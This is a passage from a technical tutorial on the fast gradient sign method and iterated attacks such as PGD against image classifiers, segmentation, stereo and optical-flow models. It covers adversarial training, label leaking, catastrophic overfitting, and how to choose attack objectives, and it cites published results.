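Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not all adversarial examples come from fragile features, since another researcher had constructed some that do not exploit them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether fragile features are useful at all.

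The three explanations are partly compatible. Tilting and fragile features concern where the gradient points, while linearity concerns how far an attacker can follow it in a straight line. A model with a tilted boundary or fragile features but a strongly curved loss surface may have nearby adversarial examples that a single sign step misses.

### Curvature, overshoot and flat regions

A second-order approximation shows how a step can be too long. Let $p = \text{sign}(g)$ be the direction of the sign step, α its size and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the objective:

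$$J(x+\alpha p) \approx J(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,p^\top H p$$

If $p^\top H p$ is negative, the objective rises, peaks and then falls. It returns to its starting value at twice the distance to the peak, and a longer step improves the model's answer.

Computing $H$ for an image is impractical, but Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, estimate the peak from a second gradient $g'$, taken after a trial step of size α. With

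$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r} \quad (r < 1)$$

a value of $r = 1$ means that the slope hasn't changed. At $r = 0.5$ the peak lies at twice the trial step, and at $r = -1$ it lies halfway back, so the trial step has gained nothing. (Their training method uses a fixed number in place of the α in the numerator and caps the result.)

If the logits are linear in the pixels, cross-entropy is a convex function of the pixels, so overshoot cannot happen. In the two-pixel bus model, the loss rose more than predicted. So if a network's cross-entropy loss falls as ε grows, the cause is the network's nonlinearity.

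In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how quickly the benefit of a longer step diminishes. They attacked Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 76.8% on clean images, 40.7% after an FGSM step of 2 grey levels and 36.7% after a step of 16, so making the step eight times as long lowered accuracy by only four more percentage points.

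They also tried a targeted version, which steps towards the class the model considers least likely. In a separate run, accuracy was 27.2% at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. A single sign step can get weaker as ε grows because it has to move the full distance, whereas the best possible attack can't, since every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16. Testers should therefore try several values of ε, including small ones.

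In flat regions of the loss, the gradient gives no usable direction. When the correct logit leads the others by about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and its contribution to the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. When the lead exceeds about 100, the other classes' contributions also round to zero. The sign step then leaves the image unchanged, and the model appears robust to the attack.

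### Iterated FGSM and PGD

Taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one avoids much of the problem. Kurakin and colleagues describe the basic version, iterated FGSM, which starts at the original image. Each step moves every pixel by one grey level in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips it to within ε of its original value. For ε = 16, they took 20 steps.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually adds a random starting point within the allowed range. In pseudocode, with α as the size of one step:

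```
x_adv = x + uniform noise between -eps and eps   # PGD only
x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
repeat n times:
    g     = gradient of J with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)        # the projection
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
```

The projection limits the total change to ε, however many steps the attack takes. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves to the edge of its range and stays there. If the sign changes, the pixel reverses direction and may finish anywhere within that range. Each step needs a new gradient, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps.

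Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16. They also tried each perturbation on a second Inception v3, trained from a different random initialization. The error rates include the images that the models already got wrong, about a fifth of the total.

| Attack | Error on the attacked model | Error on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% |
| Iterated FGSM | 78% | 51% |
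| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% |

Iteration raised the error by 13 points with the same objective. Changing the objective then raised it to 100%, so an attack's strength depends on more than the number of steps. On the second model, one step did as well as twenty. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the details of the network they attack. FGSM is therefore a reasonable choice for transfer tests, even though it is the weakest of the three attacks on the original model.

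Teymourian and colleagues recently reported results for an adversarially trained network on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 84.69% on clean images, 57.51% under FGSM and 45.56% under PGD-10. For a version trained without their step-size rule, accuracy was 28.30% under FGSM and 17.23% under PGD-10. Reporting only the FGSM results would have overstated the accuracy under attack by 11 or 12 points.

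If a sign step changes the model's answer, the resulting adversarial example is enough to prove that the model is vulnerable on that image. If the answer stays the same, the tester has checked only one point within ε. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, which can be much lower and is almost zero for some models trained on FGSM examples.

### Training on FGSM examples

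Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with an objective that gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions:

$$\tilde{J}(x) = 0.5\,J(x) + 0.5\,J\big(x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big)$$

Training on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 cut the network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on clean digits. A larger network trained the same way averaged 0.782% error over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial examples.

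Two control runs used random noise instead of FGSM perturbations. The error on FGSM examples was still 86.2% with noise that moved every pixel up or down by ε, and 90.4% with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the perturbation.

The 17.9% error rate measures resistance to the attack the network was trained on, and the results hint that it understates the remaining weakness. FGSM examples made on the original, undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the new one, slightly more than examples made on the new network itself. An attack with full access to a model should normally do more damage than a transferred one. If it does less, the model's gradients may have become a poor guide to which perturbations cause errors.

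Kurakin and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions, made by a single step towards the least likely class, and varied ε at random up to 16. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
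| Iterated FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training raised accuracy under the one-step attack almost to clean accuracy, but it gave no useful protection against the iterated attacks. Under iterated FGSM, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM itself, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8, so the attack appeared to improve its accuracy.

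They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change. A comparable run used a step towards the least likely class, which doesn't depend on the true label, for both training and testing. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial ones. The effect also vanished under iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

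Label leaking also occurred in the 2014 MNIST experiment. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined that classifier and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to hide the attack's damage. To prevent leaking, they recommend computing the step from the model's prediction instead of the true label. If accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images, the tester should suspect leaking or a faulty computation before crediting the model with robustness.

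### Gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples, although such examples still exist nearby. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) sketches one way this can happen. If training increases the correct logit's lead on every image without changing any answer, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks exponentially with that lead. Attacks with few steps then stall on a flat loss surface, while longer ones still reach the decision boundary.

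Masking can appear suddenly during training on FGSM examples. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network stays accurate on FGSM examples but its accuracy under PGD collapses.

Pan trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and ε = 8/255. Within one epoch, a single pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%. He repeated the training and saved the weights much more often. Between two saves 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the FGSM step had become perpendicular to an attack that worked.

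A weak iterated attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Three such steps move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the limit of 8/255, but the attack fails mainly because three steps are too few to escape the flat region.

Teymourian and colleagues measured FGSM accuracy on a collapsed model at many values of ε. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, so testing only at the training value would have missed the weakness. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this problem in 2016. Their networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, so the researchers varied ε during training.

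### Random starts and later remedies

The best-known remedy is to add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image, compute the gradient at the noisy image, take one sign step and clip the result back to the allowed range. The noise makes the training perturbations more varied and adds almost no computation, but the remedy doesn't always work.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods with the same networks and settings, using three random seeds each. They tested the models with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks that needs no manual tuning. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The PGD row includes weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training.

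| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| Sign step with random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
| Sign step with larger random start, no clipping to ε | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |

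The random start helped on average, but its results varied widely between seeds. Even 50 PGD steps overstated the robustness of every model in the table by 3.7 to 5.3 points.

The 37.28% for the plain sign step is fairly high for a method that collapses, probably because it comes from an early version of the model, saved before the collapse. Pan and Yao kept the version of each model with the best PGD-10 accuracy during training, and in Pan's runs with the same settings the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 of 100. Training for all 100 epochs and keeping the last version would probably give a much worse model.

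Researchers still disagree about what triggers the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to "abnormal" training examples, on which the sign step lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these appear before the collapse, and its proposed remedy penalises the changes they cause. Teymourian and colleagues attribute such examples to overshoot. Their remedy draws a random step for each pixel, up to the step size estimated earlier, and adds a random start.

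They tested several remedies on PathMNIST without retuning them for the new images. Their method kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.89% for the penalty on abnormal examples and 0.42% for plain FGSM training. A remedy that prevents the collapse on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other images.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the collapse to gradients that concentrate in few input values. It replaces the sign step with one based on a different norm, so pixels no longer all move by the same amount. Training with this step, a random start and a penalty on changes in the output reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same training with the ordinary sign step collapsed on one of three seeds.

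*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a planted pattern triggers a particular output. On this view, the network overfits to the training perturbation as if it were the trigger. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking.

When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their collapsed values, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77%. Because the change hardly affects the training loss, minimizing that loss does little to reverse it. His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value.

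Pan combined the reset with a modified training method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The result also depends on the threshold, and with 10 points instead of 8, one of these runs ended at 7.94%. The reset doesn't rescue plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

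The best remedies all score close to 50% on CIFAR-10, so their accuracy does little to show which explanation is right. The explanations may also describe different parts of one process. For someone judging a finished model, the cause matters less than the attack used to test it. If the model trained on single-step examples, its accuracy under FGSM provides almost no evidence of robustness.

### The trace left by a full-size step

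The sign step can also be easier to detect than PGD, because neighbouring pixels often move by the full ε in opposite directions. With ε = 16/255, two neighbours that start out equal can end up 32 grey levels apart. This adds high-frequency noise across the whole image, including smooth areas.

Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measures this noise by adding up the squared brightness differences between nearby pixels and dividing by the sum of the squared pixel values. The calculation needs only the image. He tested the measure on a photograph of peppers with SqueezeNet, a small classifier, and ε = 16/255. The FGSM version, which SqueezeNet labelled "doormat", had a ratio 4.1 to 5.0 times that of the clean image, depending on how he calculated the differences. A 20-step PGD version had a ratio only 1.9 to 2.2 times that of the clean image, although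 SqueezeNet was almost certain that this version showed a maraca.

PGD leaves a weaker trace because it changes many pixels by less than the limit ε. A smooth wave pattern with the same ε changed the ratio by only about 1%, so the ratio responds to fine detail rather than to the size of the perturbation.

Corbino tested one image on one network and ran PGD without a random start. He gives no false-alarm rate, and photographs of grass or gravel might have high ratios without any attack. He notes that an attacker who knows about the detector could keep the ratio low, but the attack would then be less successful or need a larger ε.

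## Choosing a different objective for the same step

The derivation of the sign step used no special property of the training loss. It needs only a number whose gradient the tester can compute. For any such number $S$, the step is

$$x' = x \pm \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x S)$$

with a plus sign to raise $S$ and a minus sign to lower it. $S$ could be a single logit, the average distance that a depth model predicts, or a loss summed over every pixel of a street scene. To first order, the step changes $S$ by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x S\|_1$ in the chosen direction. Clipping, rounding and the units of ε work as before.

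$S$ is usually a proxy for the outcome a tester cares about. The tester may care whether a car brakes or whether a game-playing program loses, while $S$ is a loss or a score inside the network. The step can therefore change $S$ as predicted without changing that outcome.

### What the objective must satisfy

Computing the gradient requires a chain of differentiable operations from the input to $S$, which some systems lack. Many programs that recognise actions in video classify the optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The tester can't use a gradient that stops at the flow to change the frames. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) solved this by computing the flow with FlowNet2, a neural network, so that the chain rule could carry the gradient through the classifier and this network to each frame.

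$S$ also can't be the result of a hard decision. A classifier's label is an argmax, the position of the largest logit, and a tiny change to the image almost never alters it. The label's derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the boundary between two labels. Accuracy, the number of detections and mAP have the same problem.

Finally, the gradient must not be zero at the starting image. It can be zero if the classifier is very confident or if the objective measures distance from the model's own prediction.

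### Substitutes for quantities without a useful gradient

The simplest remedy is to use the values that determine the hard decision, such as the logits instead of the label. The tester computes the step from these values, then measures the original quantity on the perturbed input.

If the hard operation is in the middle of the system, the tester can keep it in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, treat it as if it returned its input unchanged. This is called the straight-through estimator. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to attack a network that recompressed each image as a JPEG at a random quality before processing it. The compression had seemed to protect the network against an iterated attack that ignored it, but it gave only a marginal benefit when they used the estimator and averaged the gradient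 over 10 random draws.

Wiyatno and colleagues list two other options. Houdini attacks a model through a non-differentiable performance measure, and ZOO estimates gradients from the model's outputs. This estimate still requires outputs that vary smoothly. If the model outputs only a label, two nearly identical images will get the same label, and the estimated gradient will be zero.

### Constants cancel, relative weights don't

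As with the training loss, multiplying $S$ by a positive constant leaves the step unchanged. (Low-precision arithmetic is an exception. Standard 16-bit numbers can't represent values below about 0.00000006, so a larger constant can keep small derivatives from rounding to zero.)

The weights within a sum do matter. Suppose $S = S_1 + \lambda S_2$, and the two terms have derivatives $a$ and $b$ with respect to some pixel. If $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, λ has no effect on that pixel. If their signs differ, the pixel moves in the direction of $a$ when $|a| > \lambda|b|$ and in the direction of $b$ when $|a| < \lambda|b|$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.2$, the pixel gets brighter at λ = 1 and darker at λ = 2. It moves by the full ε in both cases, so changing λ affects how many pixels move in the direction of each term, but not how far they move.

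Setting λ = 1 doesn't guarantee that the two terms have equal influence, because one gradient may be a thousand times larger than the other. Comparing $\|\nabla_x S_1\|_1$ with $\lambda\|\nabla_x S_2\|_1$ before taking the step shows whether one term will determine the sign of the step at nearly every pixel.

A recent example comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*. They tested a classifier protected by a second model that flags adversarial images, and the attack had to get past both. Its objective was

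$$S = \lambda_{\text{cls}}\,L_{\text{cls}} - \lambda_{\text{det}}\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss and $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the flagging model's loss for the answer "clean". Raising $S$ makes the classifier worse and the image less suspicious. One version of the attack was a single sign step of 8/255.

That version takes its gradient at the original image, which the flagging model normally already classifies as clean. The second term therefore steers the step toward making the original look even cleaner rather than toward hiding the perturbation that the first term adds. Attacks with several steps can correct for this because they recompute the gradient on a perturbed image, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran three of those.

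### Targeted steps and their signs

For a targeted step, the tester picks a wrong class $t$ and tries to make it more probable. The cross-entropy loss for the label $t$ is $-\ln p_t$, which falls as $p_t$ rises, so the tester lowers it:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))$$

Raising $S = \ln p_t$ with a plus sign gives the same step.

In the two-pixel model from earlier, the untargeted step brightened the first pixel and darkened the second, which helps "truck" most. The loss for the label "car" has the gradient (6.31, −1.04), so a targeted step towards "car" darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With ε = 0.1, this step raises the probability of "car" from 0.035 to 0.070, but the model still predicts "bus". A single step towards an unlikely class often fails to change the prediction.

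Testers still choose unlikely classes as targets because the resulting errors are more serious. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and that an untargeted attack may only cause a model to mistake one of these similar breeds for the other.

A tester can also make the opposite of the sign error covered earlier (a minus sign with the true label) by using a plus sign with the target label. This pushes the image away from a class the model wasn't going to choose anyway, so the attack fails and the model looks robust.

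Copying a published formula can lead to this mistake. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, describe a targeted attack towards the class "tennis ball" but print the untargeted formula, which raises the loss for the image's own label. Their code evidently didn't follow that formula, since a ResNet-50 classifier labelled their perturbed photograph of a Labrador "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. They used a library that takes the target as a separate argument and presumably sets the sign itself.

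They also gave images generated using classifiers to two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and saw no visible effect. They attribute this to the cropping that detectors do around each object. A simpler explanation is that the objective came from a different network, since their tennis-ball image also failed to fool a second classifier, VGG16. A test of a detector should use an objective computed from that detector.

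Captions also kept their basic meaning, with the description of a snowboarder changing from "A man flying through the air while riding a snowboard" to "A person jumping a snow board in the air". For a model that writes text about an image, a suitable $S$ would be the log-probability of a chosen sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

### Cross-entropy against the logit difference

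A tester who wants to lower one class and raise others might expect to need a special loss, but cross-entropy already does this. Suppose the logits are 8 for bus, 2 for truck and 1 for car, and the image shows a bus. The probabilities are 0.9966, 0.0025 and 0.0009, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are

$$(-0.0034,\ 0.0025,\ 0.0009)$$

Raising the loss lowers the bus logit and raises the other two. The three derivatives add up to zero, so the gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of logit differences:

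$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Truck gets 73% of the total weight and car gets 27%. Cross-entropy therefore concentrates on the wrong classes that the model already considers most likely. With only two classes, the sum has a single term, and cross-entropy and the logit difference give exactly the same sign step.

The logit difference $S = z_{\text{truck}} - z_{\text{bus}}$ has fixed weights of +1 and −1 on these two logits and zero on all others. The table compares these objectives with targeted cross-entropy and with the Hot/Cold attack, which weights the two logits by their own values. Each row gives the direction the step pushes the logits.

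| Objective | Bus | Truck | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | −0.0034 | +0.0025 | +0.0009 |
| Cross-entropy, targeted at truck | −0.9966 | +0.9975 | −0.0009 |
| Logit difference, truck minus bus | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Hot/Cold, truck hot | −8 | +2 | 0 |

On an image that the model classifies as a bus with high confidence, targeted cross-entropy gives almost the same step as the logit difference, but untargeted cross-entropy can give a different one. Suppose that brightening one pixel changes the bus, truck and car logits at rates of 1, 1.5 and −1. The truck-minus-bus difference then rises at a rate of 0.5, so a step that increases this difference brightens the pixel. The car-minus-bus difference falls at a rate of 2. Untargeted cross-entropy uses a weighted average of the two differences, with weights of 0.73 for truck and 0.27 for car. This average changes at a rate of 0.73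 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 2 ≈ −0.17, so the cross-entropy step darkens the pixel.

The logit difference suits a test of one specific confusion, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign. It doesn't constrain the logits of other classes, so a step can make the truck and bus logits equal while the car logit rises above both. If any misclassification counts, the tester can use cross-entropy or subtract the correct logit from the largest of the others.

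### Saturation and underflow

The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy rounds to zero when the model is confident enough. Even before it reaches zero, rounding can change the direction of the step.

With logits of 20, 2 and 1, the true derivatives are about (−2.1, 1.5, 0.6) × 10⁻⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of bus rounds to 1, so the first derivative becomes zero. The other two stay nonzero because floating-point numbers can represent tiny values accurately, but not values that differ from 1 by a tiny amount. Following the computed gradient still pushes the truck and car logits up but no longer pushes the bus logit down. A pixel that mainly affects the bus logit may then move the wrong way, or not at all.

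The logit difference avoids this because its weights don't depend on the model's confidence. Targeted cross-entropy also works well here, since it saturates only once the model is nearly certain of the target class.

Using a probability instead of its logarithm makes less difference than one might think. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, compared the two on small two-dimensional problems. The gradients of the probabilities were sharpest near the decision boundaries, while those of the log-probabilities were more even within each region. For a single output, however,

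$$\nabla_x \ln p = \frac{\nabla_x p}{p}$$

and dividing by a positive number leaves the sign step unchanged. The choice matters when $S$ adds up many outputs, because the division then changes their relative weights. Logarithms are also safer for an unlikely target, whose probability and gradient may both round to zero.

### The Hot/Cold attack

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, wanted many different adversarial examples from each training image, whereas FGSM gives only one direction. Their Hot/Cold attack picks a "hot" class to move towards and treats the current class as "cold". It starts backpropagation at the logits with a hand-made vector:

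$$\omega_j = \begin{cases} |z_j| & \text{for the hot class} \\ -z_j & \text{for the cold class} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This gives the gradient of a weighted logit difference with the weights held constant. For the bus image, with truck as the hot class, the weights are +2 and −8, so the attack puts four times as much weight on lowering bus as on raising truck. Choosing car instead of truck gives a different direction, and an image of a digit has nine possible directions.

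Adding the same constant to every logit changes the weights but not the softmax probabilities. Adding 10 turns the weights into +12 and −18. Subtracting 10 turns them into +8 and +2, and the attack then raises the class it should lower. Rozsa and colleagues report that any positive hot value and any negative cold value help, so fixed weights of +1 and −1 would avoid the problem.

Their main version follows the raw gradient and searches along it for the nearest image the network gets wrong. They also tried the sign of the gradient, which produced images less similar to the originals on their perceptual score.

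To test the examples as training data, they fine-tuned LeNet, a small digit classifier, on each type of example separately, then measured its errors on ordinary MNIST digits and on 70,000 adversarial images.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| FGSM | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| Hot/Cold, five classes, sign | 0.733% | 29.29% |
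| Hot/Cold, five classes, raw gradient | 0.723% | 21.52% |
| Hot/Cold, nine classes, raw gradient | 0.683% | 21.10% |

The last column favours Hot/Cold, because 12 of the 14 types of adversarial image in the test set came from that attack and 11 of those used the raw gradient. The clean errors are a fairer comparison. They also improve with the number of classes, but the differences are small.

### Segmentation: a sum over pixels

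A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, such as road, car or sky. Its usual training loss is the sum or average of one cross-entropy per pixel, and the sign step can use it directly:

$$S = \sum_i L_i$$

Arnab and colleagues tested eight architectures in this way on two datasets. They used 346 validation images from Pascal VOC, a collection of internet photographs with 21 classes, and 500 from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes. The step size ranged from 0.25 to 32 grey levels. They reported the IoU ratio, the overlap between predicted and true regions under attack divided by the same overlap on clean images.

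At ε = 32, one step cut the ratio for the network PSPNet to 27.9% on Pascal VOC and to 2.5% on Cityscapes. The researchers suspect that because street scenes vary less, networks trained on them learn weights that are easier to attack. On Cityscapes at large ε, the single step also beat an iterated attack, but the iterated attack aimed at each pixel's least likely class, so the two attacks differed in objective as well as in number of steps.

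Every network lost at least 9% of its IoU at ε = 0.25. Saving the image with 8 bits removes a perturbation that small, so this result applies only to images that stay in memory.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on the image size at which the tester computes the gradient. Deeplab v2 processes each image at several sizes. A perturbation computed at full size with ε = 8 reduced the full-size branch to 37.7% of its clean IoU, but one computed at half size reduced that branch only to 93.6%.

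Unlike a classifier's loss, this objective has thousands of terms that compete for the same input pixels. Cross-entropy gives most weight to output pixels that are already misclassified. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 5% at one pixel, the derivative for the correct logit is −0.95. At a pixel where the correct logit is 8 and the others are 2 and 1, it is −0.0034, about 280 times smaller. The step may therefore mainly raise the loss at pixels the model already gets wrong, so the total loss can rise a lot while few labels change.

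*SegPGD* (2022) deals with this by splitting the loss into one sum over correctly classified pixels and another over misclassified ones, so that they can be weighted separately. Another solution is to sum logit differences over only the correctly classified pixels. *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) also found that FGSM damaged medical segmentation models more with an alternative loss than with the training loss. The same competition arises in detectors, where the loss is summed over candidate boxes.

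### Regression: a distance from a reference

Regression models output quantities instead of classes. For example, a stereo network takes a left and a right image and predicts each pixel's disparity, which is how far a point shifts sideways between the two views. Nearby objects shift more, so disparity gives depth. The natural objective is the distance between the prediction and a reference value, usually the ground-truth measurement.

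Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, took one sign step on each image of a stereo pair, using the network's loss against the true disparity. They tested three networks on 40 validation pairs from KITTI 2015, a driving dataset with laser measurements. They counted a pixel as wrong if its predicted disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%.

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.02 |
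|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.33% | 4.18% | 42.09% |
| DeepPruner | 1.15% | 5.93% | 59.86% |
| PSMNet | 3.27% | 38.11% | 97.33% |

Gaussian and uniform noise of comparable size left the errors roughly constant, so the direction of the change caused the damage. On a 0-to-1 scale, ε = 0.002 is 0.51 grey levels, so rounding to 8 bits would turn most changes into a full level and nearly double the perturbation. At this ε, most of the damage appeared in areas with little texture, such as sky, where the images contain few details to match. At ε = 0.02, it covered the whole scene.

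These error rates depend on the 3-pixel threshold because a regression model predicts no label that an attack could flip. Its error grows continuously with ε, so calling an attack "successful" means little without stating the threshold. Thresholding the error gives no useful gradient, so the step used the loss, and the threshold served only for scoring.

The choice of distance determines how much each output pixel counts. With the absolute error, every pixel has the same weight, and the step pushes each prediction further in the direction of its existing error. The squared error gives more weight to pixels with larger existing errors, so a few pixels with large errors can dominate.

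An objective can also use the network's internal features. Stereo networks match features between the two views, and *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) increases the difference between the left and right features. It reports that this causes much larger errors than attacking the output alone.

### When the reference is the model's own output

True values are often unavailable. Few real videos come with measured optical flow, so *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) used the network's own predictions on the clean frames instead. This substitute is reasonable, but it doesn't work with a single sign step.

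Let $f(x)$ be the clean output and let the objective be the squared distance from it:

$$S(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2^2, \qquad \nabla_{x'} S = A^\top\big(f(x') - f(x)\big)$$

where $A$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. At the start, $x' = x$, so the difference is zero and so is the gradient. The objective is at its minimum there, and every direction looks flat to first order. Since sign(0) = 0, the step leaves the image unchanged, and so does an iterated attack that starts from the clean image.

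Other distances don't help. The usual measure for optical flow is the average endpoint error, the average unsquared length of the difference between predicted and reference motion. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022) note in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* that its derivative is undefined where the two flows coincide. Software may return zero or "not a number" there. The cosine of the angle between the two flows is at its maximum when they are equal, so its gradient is also zero, and the cosine itself is undefined wherever either flow is zero.

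Rounding errors can hide the problem. If the outputs of two runs of the same model differ in the last digit, the gradient is tiny but not zero, and the sign function turns it into a full-size step. The attack then appears to work, but its direction depends on rounding errors and may change from run to run.

A random start moves the image off the flat point. One version, R+FGSM, first randomly moves every input value up or down by α, then takes a sign step of size ε − α from the new image, so the total change stays within ε. Wiyatno and colleagues describe R+FGSM as a way around gradient masking, but it also works when the original image is at a flat point.

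Suppose a model outputs $3x_1 - x_2$ and the input is (0.5, 0.5), so the clean output is 1. Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, and suppose the random move lowers both inputs to 0.48, which makes the output 0.96. The gradient of the squared distance is 2 × (−0.04) × (3, −1) = (−0.24, 0.08), and a signed step of ε − α = 0.08 gives the input (0.40, 0.56) and the output 0.64. The output has changed by 0.36, short of the maximum of 0.40, because the random move lowered the second input and the step then raised it. A different draw could have raised the output, so it helps to repeat the attack from several random starts and keep the result that changes the output most.

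A separate reference value also solves the problem. If the reference is the true value, as in the stereo experiment, the gradient is nonzero wherever the prediction has some error. The tester can also choose a target and subtract the step instead of adding it, to move the prediction towards that target. *CosPGD* (2023) ran iterated attacks on flow networks with a target of zero motion everywhere, and measured how far the result was from the target and from the original prediction. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) tried targeted attacks on 10 KITTI image pairs with ε from 0.002 to 0.02, and the resulting flow was closer to the target than to the true flow.

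The simplest alternative uses no reference. If $S$ is the average predicted disparity, a plus sign makes the whole scene look closer and a minus sign makes it look further away. The gradient of this average need not be zero at the unperturbed image.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) proposes using the clean prediction as the reference when the true flow is missing, and gives FGSM as one way to raise the endpoint error. Taken literally, that combination has no usable gradient, which is easy to overlook. The paper's experiments used 10-step PGD, which can work with this reference if it starts from a random point.

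The clean prediction is still a sensible reference for scoring. Schmalfuss and colleagues recommend measuring robustness as the distance between the predicted flows before and after the attack, because comparing with the ground truth mixes robustness with accuracy. The tester can use one reference to compute the step and another to score the result.

Classifiers mostly avoid the zero-gradient problem. With the predicted label as the reference, cross-entropy compares the probabilities 0.9966, 0.0025 and 0.0009 with 1, 0 and 0, and the difference produces a nonzero gradient. The step still fails in the same way for objectives that measure the divergence between clean and perturbed predictions, because the reference is then the clean probabilities and the difference is zero.

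### Policies: the distribution over actions

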